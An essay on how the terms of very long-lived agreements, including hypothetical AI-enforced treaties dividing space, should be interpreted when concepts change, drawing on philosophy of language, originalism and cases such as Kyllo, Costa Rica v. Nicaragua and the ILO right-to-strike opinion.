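# Interpreting the terms of long-term agreements after ontological and conceptual change

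## How an agreement's terms can stop fitting the world

Treaties, constitutions and contracts bind people through general words, which rest on assumptions about the world. When an assumption fails, someone still has to apply the words. Courts face this problem whenever a new machine or medical procedure appears that no statute mentions. The problem gets much worse over centuries, because physics, technology and even minds may change until nobody can say what "human", "suffering" or "territory" covers. Any such agreement has signatories, the parties who made it and whose consent gives it force. It also needs an enforcer to apply it after signing, which may be a court, an institution or an AI system.

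### Why an agreement might last that long

States have usually failed to keep their rules stable for even a few centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove the usual causes of failure. Digital error correction and copies in many places would preserve a detailed statement of goals without loss. AI systems would replace officials, who age, die and are succeeded by people with other views. An institution with enough military and economic power could then hold off challengers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant civilisation would be enough for that. They also think stability for a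 trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens interfere, though they cannot rule out every way an AI system's values might drift.

Such an institution could enforce a compromise as well as a conqueror's wishes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with serious disagreements about values could jointly design AI systems that embody a bargain between them, and give those systems the military means to enforce it. The idea is attractive because rivals today cannot bind themselves to an agreement. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post, explains that a country that disarms alone has only its neighbours' promise not to exploit its weakness, and the neighbours can break that promise as soon as the weapons are gone. If a trusted AI system held the weapons, the post argues, rivals might prefer a permanent settlement to endless competition. It concedes that faster technological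 change usually makes promises harder to keep, and that one side may win before anyone can build such a system.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill sketches how two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty. They would train an AI system to understand the treaty and take its enforcement as a goal, verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty, and periodically reload the original system to check the working ones for drift. Such a treaty could divide the resources of space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If star systems prove far easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them could last indefinitely.

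Parties also have a reason to sign early, even though signing early makes an agreement harder to word. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a case in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units and will otherwise fall to 1. If each values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, the gamble is worth as much to each side as a certain 100 units, because the logarithm of 100 lies halfway between those of 1 and 10,000. An even split would give each side 5,000. As one side pulls ahead, the joint gain from a deal shrinks, and the leader will refuse an even split once its chance of winning passes roughly 92 per cent. The essay cautions against rash deals and untested enforcement, but the parties in its example still have reason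 to sign when they know least about the world in which the agreement's terms will have to apply.

An agreement's drafters may also record too little of what they thought. Finnveden and colleagues observe that writing carries information at a low rate. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technologies, because they did not write down enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues favour preserving minds that an enforcer could question. They also mention a harsher remedy, in which the institution halts technological and social progress so that no case ever arises that the original values cannot settle. Few parties dividing a region of space would accept this, because they would want to do new things with it.

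### Words and what they cover

The *extension* of a term is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "cat" is the set of all cats. *Reference* is the relation between a term and the thing or kind it picks out. A man who calls "Rex" to his dog refers to that dog even if he is wrong about its breed. An *ontology* is the set of kinds and states that the world contains, according to a person, theory or agent. A small child's ontology may include the tooth fairy.

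Some familiar problems with words can be fixed. An *ambiguous* word, such as "bank", has quite different meanings, and the rest of the sentence normally shows which one the speaker meant. A *vague* word, such as "tall", has borderline cases, but people can define it more precisely when they need to. For example, Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, offer the rule that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres.

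*Open texture* is harder to fix. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, asking whether the cat next door would still be a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Shapiro and Roberts define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor any fact about the object determines whether the term applies. Even precise terms can have open texture. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. He held that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture, because whoever writes a definition cannot close gaps that nobody has thought of.

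Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness and does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters to an enforcer because more zoology might reveal whether the giant creature is a cat, but only if there is a fact to discover. If there isn't, the case is one of *indeterminacy*, and research won't help. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, makes the same distinction in law, where an indeterminate rule is always uncertain, but an uncertain rule may have one right answer that nobody has found yet.

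Lawyers know this problem best from an example in Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which logic alone cannot decide. He held that someone has to take responsibility for deciding these cases, and that a decision is sound because of some idea of what the law ought to be.

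Hart later used the phrase "open texture" too, but Bennett Moses points out that he meant something milder than Waismann did. A careful drafter could have listed Hart's doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, but not a machine that nobody had conceived of. Waismann's version is the main concern for an agreement meant to last ten thousand years, because drafters can't prevent the doubts that unforeseen technology brings.

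The legal scholar Lon Fuller objected to Hart's example, arguing that a rule can be in doubt even when every word in it is clear. In a reply that Schauer (2008) recounts, he imagined some patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

Shapiro and Roberts note that open texture often comes to light when something that speakers had taken for granted turns out to be false. For example, nobody specified that cats stay dead, because nobody needed to. Ordinary speakers can easily repair the word by deciding whether it covers the new case, letting it take on two senses, or coining new terms. This is harder for signatories, because each of those repairs may move land or votes from one party to the other, and the party that loses can fairly object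 that it never agreed to the new meaning.

### Four kinds of change

In the 1960s, mechanical ventilators produced a kind of patient no doctor had seen before, who showed no significant brain activity but kept breathing with the machine's help. Whether these patients were dead affected whether surgeons were allowed to take their organs and whether switching off the machine was killing. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, call this a conceptual gap, which doctors and ethicists filled with a new concept, brain death. This example shows the plainest kind of change, in which a *new case* appears that the old words neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude.

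In vitro fertilisation *split* the concept of "mother" by making it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. Adoption aside, the mother had always been the woman who did both. A rule that gives custody to the "mother" therefore became uncertain, as Bennett Moses observes, although nobody had thought the word vague. Investigating the two women further would not help, since everyone may already know exactly what each of them did. People had used the word on the assumption that these features go together, so its established meaning does not determine who the mother is when they don't.

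Sometimes a term *turns out to refer to nothing*. Early modern statutes made witchcraft a crime and courts convicted people under them, but nobody had the powers the statutes described. Unlike with a split concept, the enforcer has no candidates to choose from, and can either treat the clause as void or look for the real thing closest to what its makers believed in. Researchers who study artificial agents call it an *ontological crisis* when an agent's goals are stated in an ontology it has since replaced.

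The last kind of change is easy to miss, because the term *still applies but no longer draws the distinction that mattered*. A California provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Impotence picked out the men who obviously could not be fathers. Then blood tests began to rule out fertile husbands as well. The meaning of "impotent" had not changed, but the line it drew had become arbitrary, and in 1980 the rule was changed to admit the tests. Bennett Moses, who describes this case, gives a starker example about cattle. To protect open grazing, some American states let landowners claim for damage by cattle only if they had put up a lawful fence. Barbed wire then made it cheap to fence huge tracts, so statutes written to keep the range open no longer did so, though an enforcer who looked only at the words "lawful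 fence" would have noticed nothing wrong.

Hopster and Löhr have a similar scheme. Besides gaps, they distinguish overlaps, where competing concepts or conceptions fit the same new thing, and misalignments, where an established concept no longer serves the goals of the people who use it. They do not claim the list is complete, and it has no category for terms that refer to nothing. That may be because their cases come from technology, which mostly adds things to the world. Findings that something we believed in does not exist tend to come from science.

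### An invented agreement

Suppose that two parties, A and B, divide a region of space between them. Under their agreement, nobody may create suffering in B's share, every human keeps a vote, and neither party may enter the other's territory. An AI system enforces these terms. A cares a great deal about suffering and gave up some star systems to get the ban on creating it, so if the ban fails, A loses what it bargained for.

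Some centuries later, B builds machine workers. The machines avoid damage, learn from it and report distress when damaged, but nobody knows whether they feel anything. The signatories had thought mainly of people and animals, and assumed that in them such behaviour came with feeling. A now says that B is creating suffering on an enormous scale, while B says that it has built well-designed machinery.

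Meanwhile, a woman in B's share has ten thousand copies of her mind made and runs them on computers. Each copy remembers her childhood and voting in the last election. The word "keeps" doesn't settle whether she still has one vote or there are now ten thousand and one, because whoever wrote it assumed that one voter would remain one voter.

What counts as entering B's territory can also become unclear. Suppose A sends a program by radio into B's star systems, where it runs on computers rented from some of B's citizens, and A manages its business there through the program. No ship or person has crossed the border, so A has kept the agreement if "enter" means physically crossing it. But if the clause was meant to keep A's power out of B's affairs, A broke it when the program began to run.

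Both parties may be sincere in all three disputes, and they may agree on every physical fact. The enforcer still needs a method for applying the words, and there are six main candidates. It can keep the original meaning, and apply "human" as competent readers understood the word on the day of signing. It can read each clause by the agreement's purpose, so that "enter" covers whatever would defeat the point of having a border. It can follow the thing referred to, taking "suffering" as a name for whatever state the signatories were talking about and leaving scientists to find out what that state is. It can ask what A and B would have decided about the ten thousand copies if they had considered the case with all the relevant information. It can defer to a continuing legal authority, a court or a body of scholars whose rulings count because of their office and the tradition they continue. Or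 it can translate the term formally, by working out which states in the new model of the world correspond to those the old word referred to.

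## Holding terms to the meaning they had at signing

To understand a thirteenth-century letter, a reader has to know what its words meant at the time. The legal scholar Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, gives the example of "deer", which in Middle English meant a beast of any kind. A letter that mentions deer may therefore be about cows or pigs. A modern reader who assumes the word means the animal with antlers makes a factual mistake, and later changes in English don't make that reading correct. Solum thinks the same is true of the US Constitution, which promises to protect each state against "domestic Violence". In the eighteenth century the phrase meant riots and uprisings inside a state, and the clause still has that meaning even though the phrase now usually refers to abuse within a family.

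Solum distinguishes two claims and calls a theory *originalist* if it accepts both. The *fixation thesis* holds that what a text communicates becomes fixed when people draft and ratify it. The *constraint principle* holds that officials ought to stay within that meaning when they apply the text. Solum thinks the fixation thesis, a claim about how language works, is close to obvious. The constraint principle needs a separate defence because it is about how officials should behave. A judge could agree about what "domestic Violence" meant in the eighteenth century and still think other considerations should sometimes override that meaning.

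International lawyers reached a similar position. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), the Swiss jurist Max Huber had to decide whether an island belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. The United States traced its claim to Spain's discovery of the island centuries earlier. Huber held that a tribunal must judge a legal act by the law of its own time, not by the law in force when the dispute arises. He also held that whether a right continues to exist depends on the law as it develops, a rule that the case report *Island of Palmas Arbitration Case* (1932) lists too. So Spain's discovery might once have created some kind of claim, but discovery alone could not preserve it into the twentieth century.

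Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British jurist, applied the idea to words. His 1957 *principle of contemporaneity*, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Evolving Meaning*, gives treaty terms the meaning they had in ordinary usage when the parties concluded the treaty. A handbook chapter, *The Interpretation of Treaties over Time*, still calls this the main principle but adds that it does not always make sense. For example, the International Court of Justice preferred a modern meaning in Costa Rica v. Nicaragua.

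### The case for binding the enforcer

The best-known defence of holding terms to their original meaning comes from lectures that Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave in 1995 and published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He was discussing American statutes and the Constitution, but most of his arguments apply at least as well to treaties.

One argument is that legislators consent to the text they vote on, not to one another's thoughts about it. Scalia quotes a 1982 Senate exchange about a committee report that courts might later use to interpret a tax bill. The committee's chairman admitted that he had not written the report or finished reading it, and that the committee had never voted on it. A court that relies on such a report binds people to something their representatives never adopted. The problem is worse between rivals, who may sign the same clause for opposite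 reasons. If A hoped the ban on suffering would be broad and B hoped it would be narrow, the words are the only thing they both accepted.

Scalia also argues from fair notice. The emperor Nero is said to have posted his edicts high on pillars, where they were hard to read, so that people would break the law unknowingly. Scalia thinks it is similarly tyrannical to let a law's meaning depend on what the lawgiver privately intended. But this argument gets weaker as an agreement ages. After a thousand years, the people who have to obey it will no longer speak its signatories' language, so the original meaning will also be hard for them to read. Scalia conceded part of this in an earlier lecture, *Originalism* (1989), when he said that historians are sometimes better suited than lawyers to recovering an original meaning. The argument is open to doubt even for recent laws, because *Ordinary Meaning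 and Ordinary People* reports evidence that challenges the claim that reading laws by their text gives people fair notice.

A more durable argument is that a fixed meaning is less likely to drift. Scalia warns that judges who look for a legislature's unexpressed intentions will ask what a wise person would have meant, and will answer with their own opinions. His main example is an 1892 case about a New York church that had hired an English rector. A federal statute prohibited contracts to bring in foreigners for "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court admitted that the words covered the rector, but ruled for the church because it thought Congress had been concerned only with manual labour. Yet the statute made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which would have been pointless if it had covered only manual labour. Scalia accepts that the result may have been desirable,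 but thinks the Court had no authority to reach it.

A legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can pass a new one, but a misreading of a constitution is much harder to correct, and rivals who have divided a region of space may never agree on a correction. Scalia adds that the whole point of a constitution is to prevent change, because people who adopt a bill of rights doubt that later societies will always improve. An enforcer that serves for ten thousand years could move far from the original meaning through small steps that each looked reasonable at the time. The parties could check its rulings against that meaning, which stays fixed, and this would be useful if the enforcer were an AI system whose values might slowly change.

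### Original meaning and expected applications

This view would be unworkable if it limited each word to the cases its authors had in mind, and Scalia rejects such a strict reading. The First Amendment protects "speech" and "the press". A handwritten letter is neither, but he has no doubt that the amendment stops the government from censoring letters.

Solum notes that people use the word "meaning" for a text's purpose, for its consequences in a particular case, and for what its words communicate. The fixation thesis is only about what the words communicate, so a fixed meaning can still give new results when the facts change. For instance, an old rule against putting poison in wells covers a poison that chemists invented last year. It also covers a poison that the rule's drafters wrongly believed was harmless.

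Scalia had to deal with a new device himself in *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 U.S. Supreme Court case. In January 1992, federal agents parked near Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and scanned it with a thermal imager, which turns infrared radiation into a picture of warm and cool areas. The garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot, which suggested the lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. A judge issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches", so the Court had to decide whether scanning a house from the street was a search.

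The Court decided by five votes to four that it was. Scalia's opinion quotes an 1828 dictionary to show that "search" meant then what it means now, to look through something to find something. Scalia argues that the government searches a home if it uses a device to learn details that it could once have learned only by going inside. Otherwise, he argues, new technology would erode the privacy that people had when the amendment was adopted. He says the rule applies "at least" where the public does not generally use the device.

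*Kyllo* shows that a fixed meaning can cover an invention the drafters never imagined, but the dictionary definition of "search" did not decide the case. An officer who studies a house from the pavement is searching in the dictionary sense, yet the Court had already held that this is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Scalia based his rule on preserving a certain level of privacy, which is close to reading the clause by its purpose. Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the agents had only measured heat that had already left the house. He also objected that the exception for devices in general use would remove protection as those devices became common and the threat to privacy grew. The outcome was not easy to predict, even though the justices did not disagree about what "search" had meant in 1791.

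### How reliably people can recover a meaning

A fixed meaning helps parties plan only if different readers can find the same one. Sometimes they can't, even when a treaty is young, as the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty showed. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) examined two tools that American judges use to find out what ordinary people mean by a word: dictionaries and corpora, which are large collections of texts that show how writers use the word.

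Tobia first asked 206 people which of ten things were vehicles. One group used their own understanding of the word. The other groups saw an invented word, "ailac", with either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or examples of its use from a corpus. These groups were in roughly the position of someone in the distant future who has the records but doesn't know the word. Only about half the people given the corpus examples counted a bus as an ailac. They also mostly left out aeroplanes, bicycles and golf carts, which most people consider vehicles.

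Tobia then gave 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public a list of 25 things, including a truck turned into a war memorial, like the one Fuller had used against Hart. The dictionary tended to make people's answers too broad, so that even roller skates could count as vehicles, while the corpus made them too narrow. A further experiment with 2,835 people tested ten terms, including "weapon", "food" and "animal". Across the studies, answers based on the tools differed from ordinary judgment 20 to 35 per cent of the time on average, and 80 to 100 per cent of the time for the hardest items.

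These results cast doubt on the tools, but they partly support the view. Judges, students and members of the public gave very similar answers when they relied on their own understanding, so speakers at a given time seem to share a good deal of meaning. Recovering that meaning later is difficult. Tobia imagines a dispute in 2220 over a law from 2020 that requires owners to register "vehicles". A reader using a dictionary might demand registration for roller skates, and a reader using a corpus might exempt aeroplanes. Signatories could reduce this problem by asking thousands of people about thousands of cases at signing and storing the answers, but they could only ask about cases that somebody had thought of.

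The parties could also store a language model trained on the writing of their time and let the enforcer ask it about new cases. Some American judges already consult language models. In a case about whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models could show how ordinary people use a word because they learn from writing of all kinds, from novels to gossip.

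*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged. It asked 15 models about each dispute, wording the question nine ways. A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With Llama-70B, changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of verdicts in the customer's favour by 44 percentage points, and by 46 points in a version trained to follow instructions. The paper also describes an earlier study by Choi, which used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes and found that the wording mattered a great deal.

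GPT-4 came closest to human judgment. With the best wording, its answers predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". Some of its mistakes were large. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her house. Only 17 per cent of people thought her insurance against "escape of water" covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured saying that it did.

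These figures are out of date, because the models are from 2024 or earlier and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues also took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason before answering. They warned that a party with something at stake could try different wordings until it got the answer it wanted, and this risk remains for any enforcer that relies on a model. Signatories could guard against it by fixing the form of the questions in advance.

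### When the original meaning gives no answer

Even a perfect record of past usage might not settle a case. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that some meanings are beyond dispute, such as "two" in the constitutional provision giving each state two senators. But it argues that when people of the founding generation disagreed about a provision, there was often no single richer meaning for historians to discover. The problem is deeper when the drafters lacked the concepts needed to draw a distinction, as with "mother" before in vitro fertilisation, because research into older usage can't reveal a choice that nobody made.

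Many originalists accept this. Solum uses the term *construction zone* for cases that the text's meaning does not settle, where officials have to rely on something else. Some originalists worry that judges will use this freedom to bring back their own opinions. Solum describes the default rule that Gary Lawson and Michael Paulsen therefore favour, under which judges should leave a decision to the elected branches if the Constitution gives no clear answer. The equivalent rule for a treaty would let a party do whatever the treaty does not clearly forbid, because an enforcer who adds a limit imposes something the parties never accepted.

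For A and B, much depends on whether the text is really silent. Suppose competent readers at the time of signing understood "suffering" as pain or distress that someone feels. B can't escape the ban by pointing out that the signatories were thinking only of people and animals, because those were only the cases they expected the word to cover. If the machine workers feel distress, B has broken the agreement. If the meaning is clear but nobody knows whether the machines feel anything, the default rule doesn't help, and the enforcer needs a rule about who has to prove what.

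The machines may also turn out to have states for which the signatories had no concept, and which their idea of feeling neither includes nor excludes. The default rule then allows B to keep building the machines, and A loses much of what it bargained for. A defender of the rule can reply that A knew about the rule when signing and could have asked for a broader clause or a better price. That is partly fair, since A could have expected some gaps. But A could not have known how large this one would be, and the rule gives B a reason to design machines that fall into that gap.

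The rule is also less neutral about votes than it sounds. The woman who had herself copied clearly keeps her own vote. If "human" had no settled use at signing for minds running on computers, B's government may decide whether the ten thousand copies can vote. The copies would be bound by that decision, even though they may believe that they are the people the clause was meant to protect.

To apply the border clause, the enforcer would have to find out how people used "enter" when the agreement was signed. If they already spoke of intruders entering computer systems, the clause may well cover A's program. If the word meant only physical crossing, A is free to run its business in B's star systems by radio, however much power it gains there. B could use the reasoning of *Kyllo* to argue that A is doing by radio what it could once have done only by sending people across the border. But to win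 on the original meaning, B would have to show that readers at signing understood the clause to protect B's control over its own affairs, not just that B had hoped it would.

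## Reading terms by the purpose of the agreement

An enforcer could work out what A and B wanted the border clause to achieve, and rule against A's program if letting it run would defeat that aim. It would then not need to ask how people once used "enter". This approach works well for cases like the old fence statutes, whose words still fitted after barbed wire had defeated their aim. Its defenders can add that parties make concessions in exchange for results and can't list every invention that might take those results away, so the parties choose general words and trust the enforcer to work out the rest.

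### The Vienna rules

International law gives purpose an official role in reading treaties. The standard rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Judges also apply them to older treaties because the rules count as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

Under Article 31, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, read in good faith and in context. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reading must also fit the treaty's *object and purpose*, meaning what the treaty is for. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties on interpretation, any later practice that shows such agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. The International Court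 of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) treats all this as a single combined operation, so an interpreter can consider purpose without first finding the wording inadequate.

Under Article 32, an interpreter may use drafting records to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The records can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Scalia, who distrusted committee reports, would have given drafting records a smaller role.

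Neither article settles whether the "ordinary meaning" is the one at signing or the one at the time of the dispute. In *evolutionary interpretation*, a judge reads a term by its meaning at the time of application, whereas Fitzmaurice's principle of contemporaneity uses its meaning at signing. In 1975 the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers, declined to favour either. Guillaume (2009) recalls in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* that the Institut recommended using the usual methods of interpretation to decide which one a particular provision requires.

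### Tourists on the San Juan River

The best-known case on the question is the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), usually called Costa Rica v. Nicaragua. After fighting a war in the 1850s, the two countries settled their border in a treaty of 1858. The treaty put the border along the lower San Juan River on the Costa Rican bank, so the water belongs to Nicaragua, but it gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation there "con objetos de comercio". The Court traces the modern dispute to the 1980s, when Nicaragua began restricting Costa Rican boats. In the 1990s Nicaragua charged their passengers fees and made the boats stop at army posts. Costa Rica sued in 2005.

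Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* explains that Nicaragua read the Spanish phrase as "with the articles of commerce", which would cover only boats carrying goods. Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant trade in goods and excluded services such as carrying tourists. Costa Rica replied that carrying passengers was commerce even then.

The Court read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce", partly because the sentence would not otherwise make sense. It then gave "commerce" its present meaning, which covers the transport of people. It reasoned that when parties use a generic term that they must know is likely to change in meaning, and their treaty has a very long or unlimited duration, judges should generally presume that they intended the meaning to evolve. On this account, a judge who uses the modern meaning is carrying out what the signatories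 wanted in 1858. Some vessels, such as police boats, still did not count as commercial under the modern meaning.

Gilbert Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had appointed to the bench for this case, agreed about tourists but doubted the presumption. He thought judges should read the right narrowly because it was an exception to Nicaragua's sovereignty. But boats on the San Juan had carried emigrants travelling from the eastern United States to California, and boatmen already charged for passengers. He concluded that the drafters had probably meant to include paying passengers, and so tourists. Judge Leonid Skotnikov also rejected the evolving meaning. He relied on later practice, since Costa Rican operators had taken tourists on the river for years without protest from Nicaragua. The case is therefore weaker support for evolutionary interpretation than its fame suggests, because judges could reach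 the same result on tourists without it.

Guillaume also lists earlier rulings on both sides. Judges have mostly kept the old meaning for features on a map, such as a watershed or the mouth of a river, and used a modern one for broad standards, such as the "well-being and development" of colonial peoples. The ruling closest to a case of conceptual change is a 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal. Their former rulers, Portugal and France, had agreed on a sea border in 1960. The tribunal held that this agreement did not divide the exclusive economic zones that the law of the sea later created, because no such zones existed in 1960. But it held that the agreement did divide the continental shelf as later law defined it, because lawyers in 1960 already had that concept and knew that the shelf's outer limit might move. If that is right, a term's meaning can change as a concept the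 signatories had develops, but the term cannot cover something they had no concept of.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body relied more openly on changed values in its 1998 ruling in US–Shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. A 1947 trade agreement allowed measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources", which India, Pakistan and Thailand took to mean finite stocks such as minerals. The Appellate Body replied that species can be exhausted too. It held that the meaning of "natural resources" evolves, and that interpreters should read the term in light of present-day concern for the environment. The United States still lost because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

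The Appellate Body had better evidence of consent than its language about changing concerns suggests. Every member had accepted the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization, and its preamble mentions sustainable development, so the parties had in effect updated the purpose themselves.

### A right that the text never mentions

Strikes were already familiar in 1948, when the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention No. 87 on freedom of association. The ILO is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote on labour treaties. The convention does not mention a right to strike, and 158 countries have ratified it (Novitz and Hendy, 2026, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*). From 1989, employers' representatives disputed the ILO experts' view that it protects one. In 2012 the dispute stopped the committee responsible for examining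 violations from examining any. The ILO eventually asked the International Court of Justice, which answered on 21 May 2026, by ten votes to four, that the convention does protect the right to strike.

The International Court of Justice reasoned first that the convention's silence on strikes does not by itself exclude them. The convention lets workers' organisations organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and defines these organisations by their aim of furthering and defending workers' interests. A strike is an activity with that aim, so the term "activities" can include strikes. The Court then identified the convention's purpose as guaranteeing freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. Protecting strikes fits that purpose because they are one of the main tools workers use to improve their conditions.

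Later practice was less helpful because some parties had opposed the right to strike, though most accepted it, so the Court could not find the agreement that Article 31 requires. It relied instead on two 1966 human rights treaties, one of which expressly protects the right, and held that together they helped to show a common understanding among the parties to Convention No. 87. It found the drafting records inconclusive and gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies. It did not decide the scope of the right or the conditions for using it.

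The Court never holds that the convention's meaning evolved. It observes that the supervisory bodies "progressively" recognised the right, but that describes the opinions of officials. Its definition of "activities" is not tied to a date, and its argument from text and purpose would have worked equally well in 1948. The opinion therefore shows how much judges can draw from an agreement's purpose when the text does not address a question, but it does not directly support reading old words in a new sense.

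Judge Peter Tomka thought the majority had read far too much into the convention. Mishra's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that, in his view, it protected the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations, but not particular forms of economic action. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), he criticised the majority for picking out the parts of the drafting record that suited it. He also objected to using treaties that do not bind every party. One party, Saint Lucia, had joined neither of the 1966 treaties, and the majority inferred its acceptance from its failure to object. In a passage quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026), Tomka complained that "inaction is repeatedly elevated into affirmative consent".

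The drafting record gives him some support. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat wrote that several governments had stressed, apparently with good reason, that the convention was about freedom of association and not the right to strike. The Court answered that the discussion had mostly concerned public officials. Novitz and Hendy draw the opposite conclusion from the history, and stress that trade union federations had called for protection of the right to strike after fascist governments suppressed it.

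The majority's argument from purpose is also incomplete, because many powers would help workers improve their conditions, and states clearly didn't grant all of them. Pradhan (2026) makes a stronger argument from purpose in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, which is that the convention's main objective would be illusory without a right to strike. This test is stricter than asking whether a power fits the purpose, and it leaves an enforcer less room to add powers it considers useful.

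### The medicine chest

Canadian courts have read one promise both ways. In 1876 Cree leaders on the prairies negotiated Treaty 6 with the Crown. Smallpox had killed many of their people, the buffalo were disappearing, and they asked for free medicine. The written treaty commits the Crown to keeping a medicine chest at the house of each Indian agent (the local government official) for the Indians' use and benefit at the agent's direction.

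In *Dreaver v. The King* (1935), a judge of the Exchequer Court held that a treaty promise of a medicine chest entitled a Cree band to all the medicines, drugs and medical supplies it needed, free of charge. In *R. v. Johnston* (1966), a man covered by the treaty had refused to pay a provincial hospital tax. A magistrate acquitted him on the ground that the clause promised full medical care. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the Crown had promised only to keep a medicine chest at the Indian agent's house.

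Under the literal reading, a promise made during an epidemic now gives its beneficiaries nothing, because Canada no longer has Indian agents whose houses could hold the medicine chest. The Supreme Court of Canada has since held, in cases about other promises, that courts should read these treaties generously and let treaty rights take modern forms. In 1999 a Federal Court official suggested that the medicine chest clause might now require a full range of medical services, but the remark did not decide the case. No court has formally overruled the 1966 decision. The federal government pays for many drugs and treatments as a matter of policy, without accepting that the treaty obliges it to.

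### Concepts and conceptions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained how an instruction can apply to cases its author did not expect while its meaning stays the same. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but if his children later convinced him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had already covered it. He had given them the *concept* of fairness, and his *conception*, meaning his own view of what fairness requires, was only his best attempt at applying it. Dworkin thought that the US Constitution's ban on cruel punishments works the same way, so it can forbid a punishment its drafters considered acceptable.

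The lawyer Marko Milanovic, whom Opinio Juris quotes, makes a similar point about treaties. In his view, "cruel" means the same now as it did in 1789, and only people's views about which punishments are cruel have changed. He therefore thinks much of what lawyers call evolutionary interpretation applies a fixed meaning in a new way. Solum could accept this, since his fixation thesis allows an old meaning to produce new results. Scalia's worry remains, because someone has to decide which conception is best, and an enforcer will tend to choose its own.

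Dworkin's distinction works best for words like "fair" and "cruel", which people use knowing they disagree about what the words cover. It helps less with "medicine chest", but it may fit "suffering", where the signatories' focus on people and animals would be part of their conception.

### Whose purpose, and how general

Anyone who reads a term by its purpose has to decide how broadly to state that purpose. The Crown's purpose in promising the medicine chest could be described as supplying certain drugs, treating sickness, keeping the Cree healthy, or helping them survive the loss of the buffalo. All of these descriptions may be true, but the narrowest supports a claim to a box of medicines, while the broadest might support a claim to hospitals or even food.

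The same problem arose in a case about the San Juan River. The Court held that people living on the Costa Rican bank could also travel by river for their essential needs, even when no commerce was involved. It inferred this right from the treaty as a whole, including its preamble, in which the two countries hoped for harmony and common security. Guillaume objected that the treaty's only object was to fix a border, and that the Court had contradicted the treaty's wording for the sake of some 450 people. He thought the preamble could imply at most a duty to negotiate.

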